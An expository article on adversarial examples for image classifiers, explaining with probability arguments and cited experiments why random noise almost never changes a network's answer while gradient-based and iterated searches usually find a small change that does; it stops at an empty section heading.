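# Random Noise Versus Iterated Attacks on Neural Networks: Why Search Finds Inputs That Sampling Misses

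## Classifiers, perturbations and the ways an attacker can search

An adversarial input is one that someone has changed, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer or an answer the attacker chose. Nearly every picture that an ordinary image classifier gets right has an adversarial input close to it. Random noise of the same size almost never produces one, but an attacker who uses information from the model usually finds one within a few steps or a few thousand trials.

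Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared computed and random changes on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran 20,480 of the photographs through ResNet50, a widely used network. For each photograph that the network classified correctly, they used the network's derivatives to compute a single direction of change, then tried a range of lengths along it. Some length changed the network's answer for 94.2% of these photographs, and for 93.3% it did so without moving any pixel value by as much as a tenth of its range. They then gave each vulnerable photograph 2,000 random changes, up to ten times as long as the one that had worked. Only 2.5% of the photographs switched label under at least one random change. For VGG19, an older network, the computed changes worked on 97.07% of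 photographs and the random changes on 1.4%.

### An image as a point

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue brightness value for each pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers in total. With each number scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the photograph is a single point $x$ in a space of $d$ = 150,528 dimensions. Altering the picture moves the point to $x+\delta$, where the perturbation $\delta$ is the arrow from the old position to the new one. A random perturbation is drawn from a fixed distribution, such as the same bell curve for every pixel value, without using anything learned about the model.

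A classifier turns an input $x$ into one score per class, $f_1(x), f_2(x)$ and so on, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Most networks rescale the scores into positive numbers $p_i(x)$ that add up to one. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) cautions that these numbers are frequently not probabilities, though people often read them that way.

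The decision boundary is the surface where two classes tie for the highest score and the answer switches from one to the other. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ as the set of points where $f_i(x) = f_j(x)$. The distance from a picture to the nearest point on the boundary around its class is the length of the smallest change that alters the answer.

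The scores also give a measure of the network's error, usually the cross-entropy loss, $L(x,y) = -\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 when the network gives the correct class a score of 0.99, about 0.69 at 0.5, and about 4.6 at 0.01. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) describe an attack as the same kind of optimization, except that the weights stay fixed and the attacker adjusts the input to make the loss as large as possible within some set of permitted changes. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label and lowers the loss for that label instead. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

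What makes the optimization practical is the gradient. The gradient of the loss at $x$ is a vector $g$ of $d$ numbers, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. For a small enough change,

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + g_1\delta_1 + g_2\delta_2 + \dots + g_d\delta_d.$$

Suppose a toy image has three values and the gradient of the loss is (2, −1, 0.5). The change (0.01, −0.01, 0.01) has the same signs as the gradient and raises the loss by about 0.035. The change (0.01, 0.01, −0.01) is the same size but raises the loss by only about 0.005, and reversing its signs lowers the loss by the same amount. The effects average to zero over all possible choices of sign. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes the general point that noise with zero mean has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed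 vector. How far the effect of a typical draw is from zero depends on the number of dimensions.

### How large a change may be

An attack means little unless the change to the input is limited, since anyone can make a classifier output "dog" by replacing the image with a photo of a dog. The limit is called the perturbation budget, usually written $\epsilon$, and a norm measures the size of the change. Most of the literature uses one of two norms.

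The L2 norm of a perturbation is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The change (0.03, −0.04, 0) has an L2 norm of 0.05. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change one pixel value by half its range, or 2,500 values by a hundredth of their range each.

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so the same change (0.03, −0.04, 0) has an L-infinity norm of 0.04. A common budget is 8/255, or about 0.03. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets every value change by up to 8 steps. Budgets in the two norms are not interchangeable. If all 150,528 values in a photograph change by 8/255, the change has an L2 norm of about 12.2 but an L-infinity norm of only about 0.03.

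A small budget also makes the exact definition of an error less important. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three definitions of an adversarial input: the model's answer changes, it disagrees with the true label of the altered picture, or it disagrees with the true label of the original. The three nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the change is too small to alter the true label.

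The same researchers shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes and attacked classifiers at each size. The distortion needed for a given success rate fell as the resolution rose. Random noise, by contrast, seems to become less effective as images get larger. On CIFAR-10, whose tiny images have 3,072 values each, Sutton and colleagues found that random changes of up to ten times the adversarial length flipped roughly 41% of the vulnerable test images at least once in 2,000 draws, compared with 2.5% for ResNet50 on ImageNet. The direction of this difference fits the theory, but dimension is not the only thing that varied between the experiments, because the CIFAR-10 networks were small and told only two classes apart.

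### What the attacker can see

An attacker with the network's weights can compute the gradient exactly. Li and colleagues call this the white-box setting. A forward pass runs the input through the network to get the scores and the loss, and a backward pass carries the derivatives from the output back to the input. One backward pass computes all 150,528 slopes and takes a comparable amount of computation to the forward pass.

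Often the attacker can only query the model, which means submitting an input and reading the output. If the model returns its numerical scores, the attack is score-based (the soft-label setting). If it returns only the winning label, the attack is decision-based (the hard-label setting), and a query that leaves the label unchanged does not show whether the change to the input helped. An attacker who sees neither gradients nor scores can also train a substitute network on similar data and attack it with full access. The resulting input may transfer, meaning that it also fools the target.

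An attacker can estimate a gradient from a classifier's scores alone, but this takes many queries. The attacker changes one pixel value slightly and divides the resulting change in the loss by the size of the step, which gives the slope for that value. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) calculate in *Prior Convictions* that a single gradient for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with 268,203 input values, takes 268,204 queries, one for the starting point and one for each value. Changing each value both up and down is more precise but takes two queries per value, or 536,406 in total according to *GenAttack* (2018).

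Practical score-based attacks need far fewer queries than this, because an attacker can do without most of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues gave a one-step attack the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the pixel values, chose the remaining signs by coin flip, and moved each value by 0.05. More than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures changed label. About half of the coin flips also match the gradient, so the attack succeeded with about 60% of its quarter of a million signs correct, compared with an average of 50% for pure noise.

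Their query counts reflect this. With a cap of 10,000 queries per image, an earlier method that estimates the gradient from random probes needed 1,735 queries on average when it succeeded, and failed on 22.2% of images. Their own method, which also exploits the similarity of gradients at neighbouring pixels and successive steps, needed 1,117 and failed on 4.6%. (These figures are for an L-infinity budget; under L2 both methods needed more queries and failed more often.)

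An attacker who sees only a model's labels needs many more passes through the network than one who can follow gradients. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) counted passes through a ResNet-50 for attacks that look for the smallest possible change. DeepFool, which follows gradients, used about 7 forward and 37 backward passes per image. Their own Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, took 1.2 million forward passes to reach a change of similar size. An attacker would need fewer in practice, because the Boundary Attack found changes too small for people to notice much earlier in the run.

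### The discovery in 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. (Li and colleagues share the credit for identifying the problem with Battista Biggio and colleagues, who published that same year.) The authors wanted the smallest change $r$ that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label $l$ to an image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimized a weighted sum instead,

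$$c\,|r| + L(x+r,\, l),$$

while holding every pixel value between 0 and 1. The first term penalizes large changes and the second rewards progress towards the wrong label. They varied the weight $c$ to find a change that was small and still produced the label. The optimizer, L-BFGS, uses gradients and shapes each step in the light of earlier ones, so the first attack on deep networks was already an iterated one. It succeeded on every sample they tried. For AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, they displayed a set of assorted photographs which all became "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see.

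They also ran the comparison with noise on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Three small networks misclassified 2.0% to 2.1% of the clean test digits. Optimized changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel raised each network's error to 100%. Gaussian noise of the same size left the error between 2.2% and 2.6%, and noise of size 0.1 raised it only to 2.6–2.8%. Even with noise of size 1, which made the digits barely readable, the networks still classified about half of them correctly. These error rates measure the chance that one noisy copy fools the network, but they don't show whether any of thousands of copies would, which is why the 2,000 draws per image in the later ImageNet experiment matter.

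Adversarial inputs are hard to hit by sampling, as Szegedy and colleagues said, but their picture of low-probability "pockets" scattered finely through the space has held up less well. Goodfellow and colleagues showed a year later that wrong answers persist over long stretches once the input moves in a suitable direction, so direction matters more than the exact point. Paiton and colleagues later measured how many suitable directions there are. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found the nearest boundary point, then the nearest in a direction at right angles to the first, then the nearest at right angles to both, and so on. For a normally trained network, the changes became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction.

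Fifty directions give an attacker many ways to change an image, but random noise spreads over all 3,072, so only a small part of it lies along those fifty. A region can be broad along several dozen directions and still take up a negligible share of the space around an image. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) includes a very small adversarial volume in its definition of an attack, on the grounds that a few noisy samples would otherwise be enough to find an adversarial input.

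Neural networks are still vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly, but 0% under attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Special training improves accuracy under attack, though after more than a decade of work no network matches human vision on this measure. Any measured accuracy above zero is only an upper bound on the network's true accuracy under attack, since a stronger attack may succeed where the tested ones failed.

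### Direction and accumulation

These attacks have two advantages over random noise that are often conflated. First, the attacker knows, fully or roughly, which changes raise the loss. Second, the attacker keeps each partial gain and starts the next trial from there.

A single gradient step follows the gradient but doesn't build on earlier steps. The best-known example is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which shifts every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Sutton and colleagues also computed the gradient only once in their ImageNet attack, at the original photograph, and varied only how far to move, so their 94.2% result didn't depend on accumulating steps. Attacks that take repeated gradient steps recompute the gradient after each move and build on the previous ones.

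An attacker can also accumulate changes without a gradient, by proposing small random ones and keeping only those that help. Brendel and colleagues compare two random methods for the setting where the attacker sees only the label. The first picks a random direction and follows it until the label flips, but the resulting changes are orders of magnitude larger than those of ordinary attacks. The second, the Boundary Attack, builds each random proposal on the last accepted one and ends with changes about as small as those gradient attacks find.

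What an attacker knows before a step differs from what it carries over from earlier steps, and an experiment can vary one while holding the other fixed. The two are not perfectly separate, because each accepted proposal gives a little information about which direction improves the attack, and a long run of them adds up to a direction that no single query revealed. Independent noise uses neither prior knowledge nor earlier results, so after 1,999 failures the next draw is no better aimed than the first.

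## Why random noise almost never changes a classifier's answer

If the decision boundary near a picture is flat, a short calculation gives the chance that a random perturbation will cross it.

### The flat-boundary formula

Suppose the boundary is a flat surface at distance $r$ from the picture, and let $n$ be the unit vector pointing straight at it. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the picture across the boundary only if its component along $n$, $n_1\delta_1 + n_2\delta_2 + \dots + n_d\delta_d$, is greater than $r$. The rest of the perturbation moves the picture parallel to the boundary and does not affect the answer. An attacker who knows $n$ can therefore cross the boundary with a perturbation only slightly longer than $r$.

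A random perturbation of length $R$ is equally likely to point in any direction. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to $R^2$, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $R^2/d$ and a typical coordinate has a size of about $R/\sqrt{d}$. The component along $n$ behaves in the same way, because one can always turn the axes until the first of them runs along $n$. The movement towards the boundary therefore averages zero, with a standard deviation of $R/\sqrt{d}$. When $d$ is large it closely follows a bell curve, and the chance of crossing is

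$$P(\text{crossing}) \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{r\sqrt{d}}{R}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. This fraction is about 16% at $z=-1$ and 0.13% at $z=-3$, and it shrinks very fast after that.

For a toy image with three values, random noise of length $10r$ crosses a flat boundary at distance $r$ 45% of the time. For a photograph with 150,528 values, noise typically moves the image towards or away from the boundary by only about 1/388 of the noise's length, because the square root of 150,528 is about 388. Noise of length $10r$ therefore typically moves the photograph by $0.026r$. A crossing would be 38.8 standard deviations from the average, which has a probability of roughly $10^{-329}$. The noise would have to be about $114r$ long for a batch of 2,000 draws to have an even chance of including a crossing, and $388r$ long for 16% of draws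 to cross.

Sutton and colleagues prove a version of this result that doesn't rely on the bell curve. If the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius $R$, the chance of crossing is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2},$$

which for the same photograph is about $1.5 \times 10^{-329}$. Gaussian noise behaves much like noise from a ball, because in high dimensions nearly all Gaussian draws have almost the same length.

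The effect of noise depends on whether its total length or its size per pixel is fixed. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on every pixel value has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which grows with the image. Putting this length into the formula cancels the dimension and leaves $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$. Such noise can therefore cause occasional errors in images of any resolution, and the error rate can be used to calculate the distance to the boundary. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives an example: a linear model that errs on 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$ must have an error at a distance of about 0.23. In a photograph with 150,528 values, noise of that strength has a length of about 38.8, so the nearest error is roughly 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. The paper concludes that adversarial inputs are not surprisingly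 close, given how often the same models fail in noise.

The formula can be tested on a classifier whose boundary is flat. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat surface, to tell handwritten fours from fives. The images had 784 pixels and were each scaled to a length of 1. The shortest perturbation that changed the answer had an average length of 0.08. For 1% of random noise draws to change the answer, the noise had to have an average length of 0.97, about 12 times as long. The formula gives the same ratio, since a 1% chance corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations and $\sqrt{784}/2.33$ is 12.0. Two support vector machines with curved boundaries had ratios of 11.3 and 10.5, so moderate curvature made little difference in this task.

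### Searching a random part of the space

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the range between pure noise and the best possible attack. They picked $m$ directions at random, then searched the combinations of those directions for the shortest perturbation that changed the classifier's answer.

For a flat boundary, the result follows from the same averaging argument. The arrow $n$ has length one, and its squared length is spread evenly, on average, over all $d$ dimensions. A random set of $m$ dimensions captures a share $m/d$ of it, so the part of $n$ that lies within the set has a length of about $\sqrt{m/d}$. Moving along that part brings the picture closer to the boundary at a rate of $\sqrt{m/d}$ per unit of length. The shortest successful perturbation within the set therefore has a length of about

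$$r\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}.$$

The smallest change that alters the classifier's answer has size $r$ when the attacker can use all $d$ dimensions. If the attacker can only move along a single random line, in either direction, the required size is on the order of $r\sqrt{d}$, which for the photograph is roughly 388 times the minimum.

Because of the square root, an attacker restricted to a small fraction of the directions can still succeed with a surprisingly short perturbation. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the required length is only $10r$. For the photograph, an attacker restricted to about 1,505 randomly chosen directions can usually cross the boundary with a perturbation ten times the minimal length, whereas a random draw of the same length has a $10^{-329}$ chance of crossing it. The attacker's directions are chosen without regard to the network, so the attacker's whole advantage comes from knowing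 how to combine them.

Real networks follow this rule closely. Fawzi and his co-authors tested two small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each and a new random subspace for every image. They varied the size of the subspace from the full space down to 1% of the dimensions. On average, the perturbations they found were between 1.00 and 1.10 times as long as the rule predicts. For VGG-19 at 1%, the average perturbation was about 10.4 times the minimal length, which is 1.04 times the prediction.

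The directions don't have to be fully random. In one demonstration, the perturbation could only be a combination of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at random positions and sizes in the picture. There were 228 times as many dimensions as available directions, so by the rule the perturbation would need to be about 15 times as long as the minimum. The perturbed picture looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it "pineapple".

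Network boundaries are not exactly flat, so the researchers also worked out how much curvature the rule can tolerate. At each point on the boundary, they found the largest ball, on either side, that touches the boundary there without crossing it. They used the radius of the smallest of these balls to measure the boundary's curvature. A flat boundary has room for balls of any size. Their proof covers curved boundaries between pairs of classes if the smallest ball's radius is at least about $5rd/m$.

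For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the condition requires a radius at least about 500 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction in a photograph, it requires more than 750,000 times that distance, and the constants in the proof make the requirement stricter still. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a boundary that doesn't meet it may still behave as if it were flat.

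The curvature of a surface in 150,000 dimensions is hard to measure, so the researchers looked at two-dimensional slices. The boundaries in these slices were nearly straight, except at corners where two classes' boundaries met. Curvature estimates from one set of slices satisfied the researchers' condition for subspaces with as few as a thousandth of the dimensions. This is good evidence about searches within a subspace, but weaker evidence about single random draws, because a random step must be much longer to cross the boundary.

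### Two thousand random draws per picture

Besides ImageNet and CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues also compared computed and random changes on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and pictures of German traffic signs, again with small two-class networks. For the attack, they tried 256 evenly spaced lengths between 0 and 5 along the gradient direction. On the three smaller datasets, they scaled the 2,000 random perturbations per picture to one, two, five and ten times the shortest attack length that had changed the answer.

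The table gives the percentage of vulnerable test pictures whose label changed under at least one of the 2,000 draws. For the three smaller datasets, each figure is the median over several pairs of classes.

| Pictures | Values per picture | Noise at 2 times the attack length | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
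| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

These percentages count a picture if even one draw succeeded, so the success rate of a single draw is far lower. In two CIFAR-10 examples with noise ten times the attack length, 83 of 2,000 draws changed the label of a cat picture, and 4 of 2,000 changed the label of an aeroplane picture. Even a draw that altered a pixel value by 1.83, when the full range from black to white is 1, left the cat's label unchanged.

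Networks with inputs of the same size also differed widely in how often noise fooled them. On CIFAR-10, noise ten times as long as the attack fooled the network for deer and horses on 4.7% of vulnerable test pictures, and the network for dogs and trucks on 58.8%.

### Why noise did better than the formula predicts

On CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.4. If the attack length were the true distance to a flat boundary, noise at ten times that length would have to land 5.5 standard deviations out to cross it. A single draw would cross with a probability of about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, and 2,000 draws would change the label of about 3 pictures in 100,000. In the experiment, the label changed for about 41 in 100, more than 10,000 times as many. The mismatch is far larger for ResNet50, where the formula predicts essentially no flips but noise changed the label of 2.5% of vulnerable pictures.

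Either the boundaries bend towards the pictures, or the attack lengths overstate the distance to the boundary. The researchers note that their attack gives only an upper bound on this distance. It follows one straight line in the direction that looks best at the starting point, but the nearest point of the boundary may lie in another direction.

The formula is extremely sensitive to such errors. Suppose the attack on a CIFAR-10 picture is 1.6 times the necessary length. Noise at ten times the attack length is then 16 times as long as the true distance, and 2,000 draws have about an even chance of changing the label at least once. For noise at five times the attack length, the chance is about even if the attack is 3.3 times the necessary length, and for noise at twice the attack length, if it is 8.2 times the necessary length. The CIFAR-10 results therefore fit a flat boundary if the attack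 was at least 1.6 times the necessary length on roughly two fifths of the vulnerable pictures, at least 3.3 times on about one in 40, and at least 8.2 times on about one in 600. Such errors are plausible for an attack that computes the gradient only once.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the distance for each of the two example pictures from its number of flips. For the cat, 83 flips in 2,000 draws imply a distance of about 0.61, while the attack had a length of 1.94. For the aeroplane, 4 flips imply a distance of about 0.20, while the attack had a length of 0.39. If these estimates are right, the attacks were about 3.2 and 1.9 times as long as necessary.

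The ImageNet results require larger errors in attack length. For ResNet50, random noise ten times as long as the attack has a 50% chance of causing at least one flip only if the attack is more than 11 times as long as necessary. This would have to be true for only a small minority of pictures, but an error this large is harder to assume.

The clearest evidence that the attack sometimes overstated the distance to the boundary is that noise no longer than the attack sometimes changed the label. This happened for 0.26% of the vulnerable test pictures in the bird-and-cat task and 1.84% in one of the traffic-sign tasks. It could not have happened if the attack had found the true distance, because no perturbation shorter than that distance can cross the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. The error may be partly due to the spacing of the 256 trial lengths, which were about 0.02 apart, so a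 picture 0.001 from the boundary would be recorded as 0.02 away. Some pictures in that traffic-sign task probably did lie very close to the boundary, since the successful attacks there had an average length of only 0.24.

Curvature could still explain some of the flips under longer noise. If the boundary wraps around the picture like the inside of a large sphere, sideways movement also brings the picture closer to the boundary, and a random perturbation is almost entirely sideways movement. On CIFAR-10, a sphere with a radius of about $130r$ would give 2,000 draws of length $10r$ an even chance of producing at least one flip. With a radius of $50r$, about half of all such draws would cross the boundary, far more than the 4.15% and 0.2% in the two examples.

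However, curvature explains flips from shorter noise less well. For noise of length $5r$ to have an even chance of flipping the answer, the sphere's radius would have to be about $18r$, and for length $2r$ it would have to be less than $3r$. If boundaries commonly bent that sharply, the 2016 measurements by Fawzi and colleagues would have shown it. They used a better search for the shortest perturbation, and their networks matched the flat-boundary rule to within 10%.

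Overstated distances are therefore the more likely explanation for most of the CIFAR-10 excess. Curvature may add to it at ten times the attack length, where the noise takes pictures far outside the range of real images. Repeating the experiment with a stronger attack would help separate the two explanations. If the attack lengths shrank and noise at ten times the new lengths caused almost no flips, there would be little excess left to attribute to curvature.

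Direct sampling is a poor way to check such small probabilities, because an event with a chance of $10^{-8}$ occurs about once in 100 million queries. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) instead adapts multi-level splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. On benchmark problems, the method's estimates could substitute for formal verification, which proves whether any violation exists, and they also show how rare the violations are.

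### When the gap disappears

A classifier can have a boundary close to nearly every input and still make few mistakes on ordinary data. Sutton and colleagues show why with a simple model, in which two classes of points fill two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.1 apart. In two or three dimensions, the balls overlap almost completely and no classifier could separate them. In 10,000 dimensions, a flat boundary halfway between the centres gets nearly every point right. Each centre is 0.05 from the boundary, and the points in a ball vary perpendicular to it with a standard deviation of about 0.01. A point has to be five standard deviations out to land on the wrong side, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. Variation within a class acts like random noise in this model, and most of it runs parallel to the boundary.

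The researchers also built a case in which noise succeeds. They cut a ball in half and gave each half to one class, with no gap between the halves. The classifier is perfect, but the distance from a typical point to the boundary now shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the dimension $d$ grows. The distance that fixed-length noise moves a point perpendicular to the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so the dimension cancels out. Noise as long as the ball's radius changes the label of about a quarter of the points, however many dimensions there are. In a simulation with 10,000 points and 10,000 perturbations, the rate of changed labels stayed roughly constant in high dimensions.

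If the two halves move apart by even a small fixed distance, the success rate of noise again falls exponentially with the dimension. Sampling fails when $r\sqrt{d}/R$ is large. Sampling would easily expose a classifier with no margin, but such a classifier would be useless in practice because any slight disturbance of the input could change its answer. Sutton and colleagues conclude that the margin itself is why random tests miss the adversarial inputs.

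### Two concentric spheres

For photographs, nobody knows exactly where the correct boundary between classes lies or how the data are distributed. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) used an artificial task in which both are known. Each input was a random point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to classify which sphere the point was on.

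The network in "Adversarial Spheres" (Gilmer et al., 2018) had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and was trained on 50 million points to tell two concentric spheres apart. It made no errors on 10 million new random points from each sphere. The researchers then ran a gradient search of up to 1,000 steps from random starting points, putting the point back on its own sphere after each step, so every point visited was a legitimate input with a known correct label. The search still found errors, and on the inner sphere they lay at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

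Two-dimensional slices through the space show how 20 million samples could miss these errors. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary was almost a perfect circle between the two spheres. In a slice along two directions that the search had found, the network misclassified the whole circle where the slice met the outer sphere. Random points almost never have much of their length along those two directions, so sampling is unlikely to find the errors there.

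Dimension had a strong effect. The researchers repeated the training in 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 dimensions, and below 100 the search found no errors in the fully trained networks. At 100 dimensions it found errors at an average distance of about 0.7, compared with 0.18 at 500. (A failed search doesn't prove that there are no errors, as the researchers point out.)

The researchers used a simpler network to see what had gone wrong. Its hidden units square their inputs, which makes its boundary an ellipsoid, a stretched or flattened sphere with one coefficient for each of the 500 dimensions. The network classifies every point correctly if all 500 coefficients lie between about 0.59 and 1. After training on an unlimited supply of points, all the coefficients were in this range, and the network had no adversarial inputs. After training on a million points, 325 of them were outside it. This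 second network also made no errors on 20 million random points, and the researchers estimated its true error rate at about $10^{-20}$. A random point's length is spread over all 500 dimensions, so coefficients that are too high and too low average out. An attacker can move the point towards a dimension whose coefficient is outside the range, so that its error is no longer averaged out by the others.

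The paper's main theorem links the error rate to the distance of the nearest error. Let $\mu$ be the fraction of the inner sphere that a model gets wrong. Whatever the model, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a fraction of the bell curve back into a number of standard deviations.

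The proof uses an older geometric result about regions that cover a given fraction of a sphere. The region furthest from the other points, on average, is a round cap, the part that a flat cut slices off, so we only need to calculate the distance to a cap. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so a cap that covers a fraction $\mu$ begins at a height of $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{d}$ above the equator. Almost all the points lie very close to the equator, so their distance to the cap is roughly that height. This is the flat-boundary formula again, with the natural spread of the data replacing the noise.

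On this task in 500 dimensions, if a model errs on 1% of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, to one in a million, only roughly doubles that limit, to about 0.21.

The researchers compared the limit with 60 trained networks, covering three designs and five amounts of training data. Wherever they could measure the error rate by sampling, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the best possible for that rate. The network that made no errors in 20 million trials did somewhat worse than the limit. A cap of errors at an average distance of 0.18 would cover about 3 points in 100,000, so the 10 million samples from the inner sphere would have hit it nearly 300 times. The network's errors were much rarer than that cap's but no further away.

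Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues review several similar theorems that other researchers have proved for less artificial data. In one, if the probability density of a class stays bounded, the chance that an input from that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial input nearby approaches 1 as the dimension grows. In another group of results, any non-empty region of error is close to most inputs, because certain high-dimensional distributions concentrate near the edge of any region that isn't too small.

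These theorems may not explain much about real images. When Gilmer and colleagues tested their own result against MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical region of error that covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so its error rate didn't force its errors to be that close. Unlike points on a sphere, the digits vary much more in some directions than in others, and a region of error at the far end of one of those directions can be far from most digits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, also says that the sphere theorem probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

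Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated pictures of curves, each 60 by 60 pixels, and trained a network on 66 million of them to detect whether a curve crosses itself. A gradient search that could change the pixels by a total length of 0.15 reduced the network's accuracy on new pictures from 98.75% to 12.86%. Gaussian noise of the same length was much less effective. By the flat-boundary formula, such noise moves a picture only about 0.0025 towards any given boundary.

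The researchers then restricted the search to pictures that their curve generator could produce, and recomputed the correct label after each attack. At the most effective attack setting, the network was still right 94.8% of the time. Many of the remaining errors were on curves that people also find hard to judge. The search on the spheres had found errors among legitimate inputs, but nearly all of the adversarial inputs here were pictures that the generator would never have drawn, so a larger sample of ordinary test pictures would not have included them.

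## One gradient step and many gradient steps

The fast gradient sign method spends the whole budget $\epsilon$ on a single step along the signs of the gradient $g$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

The attack requires one forward pass and one backward pass. Noise that moves every value by $\epsilon$, up or down at random, is the same size as the attack's perturbation in both norms, so the two differ only in their signs.

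### What the right signs are worth

For a linear score, $s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$, the gradient is the weight vector $w$ everywhere, and a perturbation shifts the score by $w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 + \dots + w_d\delta_d$. Under an L-infinity budget, no term can exceed $\epsilon|w_i|$. Each term reaches that limit when $\delta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$. The signed step therefore gives the largest possible shift,

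$$\epsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_d|) = \epsilon\,\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values.

With random signs, each term is equally likely to be $+\epsilon|w_i|$ or $-\epsilon|w_i|$, so the average shift is zero. The variances of the terms add up, which gives a typical shift of

$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_d^2} = \epsilon\,\|w\|_2.$$

The signed step has a larger effect than random signs by a factor of $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$. This factor is $\sqrt{d}$ if all the weights have the same size, about $0.8\sqrt{d}$ if they follow a bell curve, and close to 1 if one weight is much larger than all the others combined. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the factor is 388 for weights of equal size and about 310 for bell-curve weights.

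Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001 and the budget is 8/255. The signed step shifts the score by 4.7, while random signs typically shift it by 0.012. A random pattern would need 55% of its signs right to produce even a tenth of the signed shift, and the probability of that is roughly $10^{-329}$. Ilyas and colleagues took a step with only a fifth of the gradient's signs. On a linear score, that step would produce a fifth of the full shift on average, or about 78 times the typical effect of noise in this example.

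Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the method because they suspected that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same argument to work. Designers favour nearly linear components, which make networks easier to train. For logistic regression, the signed step is the most damaging perturbation within the budget because the loss depends on a single linear score. A logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten threes and sevens had an error rate of 1.6%, which the step raised to 99% with $\epsilon = 0.25$. A neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A quarter of the brightness range would be a large change to a photograph, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them.

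### Correcting the direction along the way

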